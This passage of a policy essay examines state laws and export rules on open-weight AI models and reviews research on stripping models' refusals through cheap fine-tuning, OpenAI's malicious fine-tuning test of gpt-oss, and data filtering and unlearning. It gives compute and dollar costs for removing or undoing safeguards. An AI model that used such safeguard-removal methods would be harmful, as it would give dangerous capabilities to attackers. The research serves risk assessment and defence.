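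The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), added a cost threshold, so a fine-tuner became a developer only by using at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spending more than $10 million. But the drafters put the same cost condition into the definition of a derivative. Read literally, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost over $10 million. If an hour on one chip costs $2 and delivers 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations, the definition would cover only fine-tunes between about 7 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and almost every real fine-tune is far smaller. The cost condition was probably a drafting error, since it defeats the purpose of the definition.

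Other clauses would have softened the effect. The developer's safety protocol had to explain how its tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include removing safeguards, however much the modification cost. Developers also had to take reasonable care to stop derivatives from causing critical harm, but they did not have to guarantee success. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere did not count. The bill also voided licence terms that shifted a developer's liability onto downloaders.

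Newsom agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on empirical analysis of what AI systems can do, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025). In his veto message, he also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

### The state laws that followed

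A year later, California passed a narrower law, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish information before or when they deploy those models. "Deploy" includes making a model available for modification and copying, so publishing the weights triggers the duty. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

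The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning that the developer applies to an existing model. A "frontier developer" is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing. Suppose a company downloads a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁵. The resulting model has passed 10²⁶, but the company did less than a fifth of the computing. On the more natural reading, the company is not a frontier developer, and neither is the original firm, whose model stayed below the threshold. A court might instead attribute the whole total to the company, because the definition of the model counts both amounts.

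SB 53 has no equivalent of the "covered model derivative". A careful developer would still consider hostile fine-tuning, because its deployment of the weights might "materially contribute" to a disaster caused by someone else's modified version. But the law lets developers choose which tests to include in their own frameworks. The law's incident-reporting rules also fit open weights poorly. One reportable incident is "unauthorized" modification of the weights that leads to death or injury, but an open licence authorises modification. The developer would still have to report a catastrophe that resulted from its deployment, if it learned that its model was involved.

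New York followed a similar path. The legislature's original RAISE Act counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its teacher was a frontier model and the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. That rule would have covered some models that inherited dangerous abilities without inheriting any weights. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces those definitions with California's and omits distillation, so a student model now counts only if it meets the 10²⁶ threshold itself.

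The amended act does not cover companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a disaster. A firm would make that argument if a stranger had altered its model.

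Illinois adopted the same approach to modification in SB 315. The enacted law counts fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ total, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Such audits would give a state better evidence that its firms followed their own procedures, but would not extend those procedures to derivatives if the firms had left them out.

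### Export controls and published weights

American export controls largely do not cover published models, because the Export Administration Regulations exclude "published" technology and software, which includes most material that anyone can download without restrictions. A company might therefore need a licence to send controlled weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish the same weights for anyone to download.

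The Biden administration kept this distinction when it wrote the first US export control on model weights in January 2025. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and exempted open-weight ones. It also exempted a closed model if a more powerful open-weight model existed. Officials judged that the economic and social benefits of open weights were greater than their risks at the time. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

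The exclusion for published material is a policy choice, and the regulations already make exceptions to it. Since 2020 they have controlled certain files for making guns on 3D printers even when somebody posts them online. Officials could write a similar exception for the weights of models with dangerous biological abilities. It would have to take effect before the weights were published, and it would do nothing about a model first published in another country.

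### A fine-tune that no threshold catches

A worked example shows how far these lines are from the changes that matter. Take a model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common estimate for models of this type is six operations per weight per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Training then takes

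6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

and a third of this is 2.1 × 10²⁴.

Now suppose that someone fine-tunes every weight to remove the refusals, using 340 questions and compliant answers of 225 tokens each. That makes 76,500 tokens, about the length of a short novel. One pass through them takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 76,500 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could do this arithmetic in 80 seconds, although a model of this size needs several chips to fit in memory. Ten passes would take ten times as long and would not change the legal result.

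| Line for the modifier | FLOP | Times larger than this fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| EU, original compute unknown | 3.3 × 10²² | 1 million |
| EU, original compute known | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 65 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 3 × 10²⁵ | 930 million |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | 10²⁶ | 3.1 billion |

The original developer also avoids the strictest duties. Its model was trained with less compute than the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk and about a sixteenth of the American thresholds, so none of these thresholds requires anyone to test it for help with weapons. The Commission could still designate it as a model with systemic risk because of its abilities.

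Lowering the lines would not solve the problem. Model size cancels out of the EU comparison, so a modifier crosses the line after training on a third as many tokens as the original developer, which here means 5 trillion. To catch the fine-tune above, the Commission would have to replace one-third with about one part in 200 million, and nearly every hospital and hobbyist who adapts a model would then become a provider. Adding dangerous knowledge also takes little computing by this standard. Ten billion tokens of biology would be a large specialist collection, but training on all of it would take only 1/500 of the computing needed to reach the current one-third line.

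Merging two models involves no training, and neither does editing the weights directly to suppress refusals. A distilled student model may be small enough to stay under every threshold, even though the teacher model's developer spent heavily on the abilities the student inherits.

Compute thresholds remain a reasonable way to choose which original developers must test, because large training runs are expensive and inspectors can find them. Legislators would do better to base rules for derivatives on what the modification did. SB 1047 moved toward this by naming the removal of safeguards in its definition of a post-training modification and setting no minimum cost. Such a rule would cover the 80-second fine-tune but not the hospital, though officials could apply it only to versions they had found and examined.

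## Release-time tests that imitate a hostile modifier

A rule based on what a modification did can only be applied to a modified model, and on the day of release there may not be one. The developer can make one before publishing the weights. Its staff can imitate the programmer in B by removing the refusals and perhaps training the model further in biology or hacking, then test the result. If the result alarms them, they can still keep the weights private.

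Developers more often test the model they intend to release. They send it harmful requests and report how many it refuses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that people can easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A refusal rate therefore describes the model only for users who don't modify it.

### Measuring a model with and without its refusals

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, built software that removes a model's safeguards and runs the same tests before and after. They wanted to measure how well a model gives accurate, usable answers to harmful requests. A direct test would need real weapons questions with expert answers, and publishing those would help attackers, so they combined two safer measurements.

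One is accuracy, *a*, on a multiple-choice exam called WMDP, which has nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They are related to weapons but harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The other is compliance, *c*, the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. For biology the researchers wrote 283 such requests with the help of one AI model and had another judge the replies. They multiply the two measurements to estimate the model's "effective dangerous capabilities", and they define the safety gap as the increase in that product when the safeguards come off:

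gap = *a*₁*c*₁ − *a*₀*c*₀,

where 0 stands for the model as released and 1 for the same model without its safeguards.

Suppose a model answers 70 percent of the exam correctly in both conditions, while its compliance rises from 5 to 95 percent. The gap is

0.70 × 0.95 − 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.665 − 0.035 = 0.63.

Someone who tested only the released model would record 0.035, a nineteenth of what the altered model scores.

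The researchers' results for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, follow this pattern. The table covers biology and a short fine-tune on 51 examples. Its last three columns are calculated from the rounded figures that were published.

| Weights | Accuracy as released | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
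| 3 billion | 0.66 | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 0.82 | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers removed the safeguards, so the weights already contained the knowledge. The largest model looks about as harmless as the smallest when released, but scores twice as high without safeguards. A second technique raised the 8-billion-weight model's compliance to 98 percent without any training. It left the quality of the model's answers to harmless questions almost unchanged, whereas fine-tuning usually made those answers worse.

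The fine-tuning was inexpensive. The researchers fine-tuned even the largest model on one machine with eight H100 chips, which would rent for $16 an hour at $2 a chip. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards when the modifier has no bad intentions. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest model on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals, its compliance with harmful biology requests still rose from 3 to 77 percent. A hospital could weaken a model's safeguards this way by accident and then share the modified model.

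The score after removal rises with every increase in model size, but the safety gap dips at 70 billion weights because that model, Llama 3.3, refused less to begin with. Llama 3.1, an older model of the same size, refused even less, and its gap is only 0.34, although its score after removal is slightly higher. If a state promised to keep its firms' safety gaps small, the firms could comply by publishing models that refuse nothing, so the score after removal is the more useful number to declare.

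A model that knew no biology but complied with 95 percent of requests would still score about 0.24 on this measure by guessing, since each exam question has four options. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that their estimate is too high if models answer dangerous questions less well than the harmless ones in the exam. It may also be too low, because the toolkit measures what a model already knows without teaching it anything new.

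### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to train the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars. This attacker could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but the budget is large relative to the cost of the original training run. OpenAI says that run took 2.1 million H100-hours, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 an hour, so $1 million would buy nearly a quarter as many hours. If computing is proportional to chip-hours, an attacker who spent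 $1 million would stay below the EU's threshold of one-third of the original training compute and would not become a provider.

The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without lowering its scores on general science questions. For biology, they then used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's better attempts at a task. They trained it to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialist questions, some of which involved finding deliberate mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program.

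They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, as a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get from the closed model by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which the company's safety framework requires stronger precautions. In biology, a High model would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. That level was close, because OpenAI had begun treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology a few weeks earlier.

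The table shows how the fine-tuned gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four biology tests.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | about 20% | above | below | no clear difference |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | below | one point above | level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | below | below | slightly above DeepSeek |
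| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | below | below | clearly above all three |

The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long-answer questions because it refused all of them. Testing only that version would have placed gpt-oss at the bottom, even though the modified model scored higher than the experts on the same test.

The difference between gpt-oss and o3 on tacit knowledge is too small to mean much. Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished gpt-oss and found that it scored one point higher than o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the finished version, ranks o3 first. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the gap as 1.2 points. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests, on which the fine-tuned gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points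 higher than DeepSeek's model with web access.

Cybersecurity training achieved little. On professional-level challenges, the model scored three points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker could perhaps make that many attempts when searching a private copy of software for flaws, but on a live system they would attract attention. Most of the model's failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and stopping early. Better tools and agent software might later reduce these general weaknesses.

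The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that open-weight models already offered, without significantly advancing it. Wallace and colleagues describe the net new harm from the release as "limited" in the version they published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

The researchers concede that they may have missed the model's maximum capability. Their training sets were small, their agent software was simple, and they did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and all of them were written, although much laboratory work depends on manual skill. A good score therefore does not prove that a novice could grow a pathogen. The model might also score poorly and still help with the one step on which a novice is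 stuck.

The outcome also depends on who carries out the attack. OpenAI used its best internal training methods, so its failure to reach High is some evidence about what most other attackers could achieve. The same failure by a small company with weaker tools would be much less informative. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international research agenda, says that worst-case assessment of open-weight models must include malicious fine-tuning, but that it is still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

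### Reviewers and critics

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the fine-tuned model had not reached High. OpenAI also asked three outside parties to examine the method before release: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and has published its own account of the review (METR, 2025).

The reviewers saw an early draft, details of the training data and results from a similar attack on another OpenAI model. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the urgent ones. For example, it added training data on finding errors in protocols and built a test with unpublished protocols. It declined a recommendation to use more elaborate agent software in every test because it expected little gain.

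METR's review had a narrow scope. OpenAI would consider only proposals it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was wise. METR's nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

The review also left out a kind of modifier that is very important for derivatives. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and publishes the new weights, which others then build on. Such a company might have more money to spend and better data than the imagined attacker, and it would have no reason to hide.

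METR's main objection was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a "holistic process". When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. The lack of published thresholds matters because the evidence was mixed. By METR's account, o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except the one on finding errors in published protocols. A government could truthfully report that OpenAI's own team had failed to bring gpt-oss to High, and another government would have no way of knowing how close the team had come.

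In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object that OpenAI measured its model against a changing standard, using its own framework and without external oversight. The objection about oversight is a little harsh, since outsiders improved the tests. But none of them could have stopped the release, and the decision remained with OpenAI, which wanted to publish.

Rival governments can repeat all the tests once the weights are public, but by then a worrying result can't prevent the release. A state that wants others to trust its tests before release would have to admit foreign reviewers, or reviewers whom foreign governments trust.

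### What other developers disclose

Few of OpenAI's competitors had published anything similar by mid-2025. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, Meta said it had assessed Llama for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. Alibaba reported how its Qwen2.5 models responded to requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for R1. As far as the researchers knew, neither Meta nor Alibaba had removed the safeguards before testing. Petropoulos and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, again without comparable evaluations. Firms may run tests without publishing them, but other states can't count those as evidence.

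One Chinese developer, Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, has since endorsed the practice in guidelines written with Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety. The guidelines, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), call worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". They would allow unrestricted publication only if the risk remained acceptable for both the original model and maliciously fine-tuned versions.

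Z.AI's GLM-5.3 has been presented as an example of a cautious release in 2026. Selected security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, other users then got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This order leaves time to act on a bad result. The description leaves out whether anyone fine-tuned the model to make it more dangerous, and it includes no scores, so it is better evidence of the release procedure than of what derivatives of GLM-5.3 can do.

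Cost may partly explain the silence. OpenAI can afford an attack with a seven-figure budget, but that could exceed a small laboratory's entire budget for a model. Almost anyone can afford to rent a machine with eight chips, so a state could require every developer of a capable model to report scores with the refusals removed, and require the expensive attack only for the strongest models.

### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

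OpenAI justified the release by claiming that the fine-tuned gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold (absolute risk) and added little capability beyond that of models people could already download (marginal risk).

The marginal claim became easier to make while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Partway through testing, two Chinese companies released newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. OpenAI ran further comparisons and concluded that these models had caught up and that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art, which helped justify its release.

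In the comparison with rival models, OpenAI fine-tuned only its own, so the rivals' worst versions were probably more capable than their scores suggest, and gpt-oss probably added even less than it appeared to. The comparison with o3 is weaker evidence of marginal risk. The public could use o3 only through OpenAI's service, with refusals and monitoring, so an attacker would probably have got less out of it than OpenAI's researchers got from the version that doesn't refuse.

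If a treaty used marginal risk as its only standard, open-weight models could become dangerous without any state breaking it. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 points on some agreed test, the best open-weight model scores 45, and a firm may publish any model that scores up to 3 points more than the best one already available. Firms in rival states take turns publishing models that score 48, 51, 54, 57 and 60. Every release complies because it scores only 3 points more than the one before. If three firms each publish twice a year, the fifth release comes within a year.

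Measurement error makes this worse. Some of OpenAI's tests have margins of error several points wide, so each firm in the example might honestly report no measurable difference from the previous model. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach the High level without any clear jump, so they want developers to consider absolute risk as well. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), when nobody tests models beforehand, people may discover that one has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it.

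The baseline can also rise through closed models. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and only light measures for those well below them. In August 2025 a model with the abilities of gpt-oss was close to o3. A year later a model with the same abilities was far behind the best closed models and would have qualified for lighter testing, although it was no less useful to an attacker. Their guidelines partly address this problem by suspending any release that crosses fixed red lines. Tse and colleagues also want developers to review periodically whether many small increases have added up.

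Defenders of the marginal-risk standard can reply that withholding a model barely inconveniences an attacker who can already download an equally capable one, but deprives researchers, hospitals and small companies of something useful. They may then turn to a rival's model that nobody has tested. A state that followed a strict rule while another let its firms publish freely could also lose the benefits of openness while its citizens faced much the same danger.

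This reply is convincing if the alternative model is equivalent. But models with equal test scores may differ in how useful they are to an attacker, because one may be cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune or less prone to invent facts. The reply also depends on taking the existing models as given, which is reasonable for a single firm because it cannot withdraw what others have published. Governments negotiating a treaty can influence what their own firms publish next, so they have some control over the baseline.

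States could use marginal risk below an agreed ceiling and forbid any release above it, whatever else is available. In the example, the fifth firm would then be in breach even though it added only three points. After that breach, everyone could download a model at the forbidden level, so the other states would gain little by holding back and the argument from availability would again apply in full. With a ceiling, observers could at least identify which state let its firm cross first, provided that the states had agreed on the tests and published the threshold.

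## Experiments on safeguards built to survive modification

An agreed ceiling would hold for longer if nobody could afford to make a published model more dangerous than it was on release. A state could then support the claim that nobody can turn the model into one that helps with weapons, and so vouch for derivatives that do not exist yet. That depends on tamper resistance, the effort needed to undo a safeguard with access to the weights. Researchers have improved tamper resistance a great deal since 2024, but in their published experiments, undoing even the best safeguards took roughly a hundred dollars' worth of computing or less.

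### Models that refuse and models that don't know

A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the long first stage in which it processes billions or trillions of words. Developers then train it to refuse harmful requests in a much shorter second stage, which leaves the knowledge in place. This is why Dombrowski and colleagues needed only 51 examples to undo the refusal training.

Developers can also try unlearning, which means removing the knowledge itself after pretraining. They adjust the weights until the model answers badly on hazardous subjects and normally on everything else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that this is extremely hard because a model does not store a capability in a separate, removable part. A little fine-tuning on related text usually brings the knowledge back.

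Inventors of such defences have tended to overestimate them. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a training method called TAR and reported that its safeguards withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. (Each step adjusts the weights once, using one batch of text.) Later tests by other researchers were less favourable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the field and put the best result that had survived outside testing at several hundred steps.

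*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine attacks, trying 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering, one of them with TAR. Harmfulness was scored from 0, for no useful answer to a dangerous request, to 1, for a specific and convincing one. Under the attack that most increased its harmfulness, every model scored above 0.74 while keeping at least nine-tenths of its original score on a general-knowledge test.

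Data filtering keeps hazardous material out of the training data. If someone removes the refusals from a filtered model, it complies with requests but lacks the relevant knowledge. They then have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which should be harder than removing refusals because it requires both suitable data and a longer training run. Filtering is also easier for inspectors to check than unlearning, because a record of the training run shows most of what went into the model.

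### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR in 2026) reports the best-known experiment on filtering. The researchers trained several language models of identical design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they removed text related to biological threats from the training data.

Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms from a list that an AI model had compiled from about 24,000 papers on hazardous biology. About 92 percent of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small AI classifier then checks the rest and rejects those about dangerous subjects. The whole process took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips and used less than one percent of the computing used to train a model. In the strictest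 version, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document that contained two or more listed terms, including many harmless ones.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions from WMDP, the exam that Dombrowski and colleagues also used. O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix the exam, because a model could score 46 percent on its biology questions just by choosing the longest answer. They dropped the questions that other models could answer without reading them. They also ran a separate test in which the model never saw the four options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers saw no decline in common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension or subjects outside biology, though they caution that standard tests may miss some effects of removing so much text.

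The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times better than models with the strongest existing unlearning methods. When the researchers instead trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the unlearning methods soon stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more dangerous knowledge than before. A hospital that adapted a filtered model would therefore be unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

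Filtering did not stop the models from using information they were given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied each with the summary of a scientific paper containing the answer, and the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous subjects, largely prevented this. However, no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the papers.

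How much this matters depends on what the user could have done without the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. It may help a novice more, since a novice may not understand the paper or know which of 50 papers to trust. Casper and colleagues say that researchers have yet to test directly whether a model without background knowledge makes worse use of such documents on complex tasks. Until someone does, a state cannot assume that a model is safe when users can give it scientific papers.

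Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. It seems to suppress precise scientific knowledge, but not habits such as using abusive language, which a model can pick up from almost any text. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use the same knowledge, so filtering out everything useful for breaking into computers would probably produce a model that is bad at programming. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem, along with filtering in many languages and the possibility that a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless text. They also note that a developer may not discover a faulty filter until an expensive training run has finished.

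### Filtering in biological models

Developers of specialised biological models rely more heavily on filtering training data. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids much as a chatbot learns from sentences, and a genome model learns from DNA. Neither can guide a novice through laboratory work, but both can help a specialist predict what a change to a virus would do. Developers usually publish the weights. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, and those of the protein model ESM3-open left out many viral proteins.

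The most careful test of this practice is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and its academic partners. The researchers trained models of an existing design, ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, each with and without viral proteins in the training data. They counted a lost ability as recovered when the filtered model performed as well as the unfiltered model of the same size.

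The filter worked as intended before anyone attacked it. As the models grew, the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered ones made only 36 percent of that gain on average, but 99 percent of the unfiltered models' gain on other proteins. Most of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and the filter barely affected predictions for some others.

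Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had left out, which restored nearly all the lost performance. The largest model required the most compute, between 14 and 24 exaFLOP (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations), or 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip. At $4 an hour, that costs $47 to $79. The fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, which would hardly matter to an attacker.

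Two earlier groups attacked the 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 itself. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned it on some virus species and tested it on a related species they held back. After 0.72 chip-hours, it predicted the held-back genomes about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. When they held back a whole genus, a broader group than a species, the improvement was much smaller, and in one of two cases 2,000 steps of fine-tuning made no significant difference.

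Wei and colleagues also compared the model's predictions of mutation effects with laboratory measurements. The correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 28.9 chip-hours, close to the level of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. But they reached 0.159 without changing Evo 2, by fitting a simple statistical formula to the numbers inside it. The filter had evidently left some relevant knowledge in the model that its ordinary output did not reveal. They stress that correlations this low do not make Evo 2 a practical threat.

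Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, had less success. They fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and, as a control, another on viruses that infect only bacteria. On 12 human viruses that neither copy had seen, the two did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The copy trained on human viruses did get slightly better at recognising mutations that help an unfamiliar virus to evade immunity. Given one such mutation and one without that effect, it would rank the right one higher 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 80 percent for an existing specialised program. The researchers had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could process at once, so they may have underestimated what a better-equipped attacker could do.

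### Why the conclusions differ

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues call filtering a promising layer of defence, while Maiwald and colleagues say it is not durable. The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with other safeguards and Maiwald and colleagues judged it against an attacker's budget. Their results imply similar costs for an attack. The four attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, and Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one full attack, using 305 million tokens, would cost about $50. They treat that much training as enough to restore the lost knowledge. Even if a complete recovery took ten times as much, it would cost only about $500.

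| Experiment | Model | What the attack achieved | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion weights | One full attack of 305 million tokens | about $50 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, 3 billion weights | Prediction of viral proteins as good as the unfiltered twin's | $47–79 |
| Wei and colleagues | Genome, 7 billion weights | Normal predictions for a held-back species | about $3 |
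| Wei and colleagues | Genome, 7 billion weights | Mutation predictions close to an unfiltered protein model's | about $116 |

The costs for Wei and colleagues are also based on $4 per chip-hour. The rows do not measure equal amounts of danger, because one concerns exam questions and the others patterns in biological sequences.

The larger difference is in the data that an attacker needs. Most known viral sequences are in public databases, in a form that a biological model can use directly, so an attacker can freely download the material that the filter removed. An attacker who wants to teach hazardous biology to a language model must first collect, select and clean suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues report that WMDP's data and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and they expect a comparable collection for an attack to require perhaps tens of thousands of dollars and considerable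 expert time. Dangerous instructions would be harder to obtain than the relatively harmless papers in their experiment.

The type of knowledge probably matters too. Related viruses share much of their genetic sequence, so a model that learns about one species learns much about its relatives. Facts about laboratory technique overlap less. This would also explain why Wei and colleagues found that ability spread easily between species but poorly between genera.

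These results give governments a reason to control the data as well as the models. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed examples from a family of viruses to predict it well, which suggests that restricting access to the most dangerous sequences could help. The protection would be imperfect, because when they fine-tuned a filtered model only on measurements from non-viral proteins, it closed 63 percent of the gap in predicting viral mutations between it and its unfiltered twin, which had not been fine-tuned. Restrictions also come too late for sequences that thousands of laboratories have already downloaded.

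### Whether larger models resist better

All these models are much smaller than the leading open-weight ones, some of which have a trillion weights or more. Several experiments suggest that filtering works better on larger models. Rathi and Radford removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

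Both results describe how little hazardous knowledge a model contains before anyone tampers with it. How much training it would take to add that knowledge is a separate question, and Roland and colleagues tested only a small attack of about half a million tokens, which they say represents a limited adversary. Their method stores knowledge of each hazardous subject in a removable part of the model. A developer could publish the weights without that part and offer the complete model to approved laboratories, which would reduce what is lost by filtering.

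Maiwald and colleagues measured how the cost of recovery grows with model size. It rose at least ninefold between 150 million and 650 million weights, and three- to sixfold between 650 million and 3 billion, a similar relative increase in size. Restoring a model with 300 billion weights would take about $8,000 if the cost kept growing in proportion to size, or about $800,000 if it grew with the square of the size. A determined group would not be stopped by $8,000, but most would be stopped by $800,000. Nobody has trained the models needed to show which estimate is closer.

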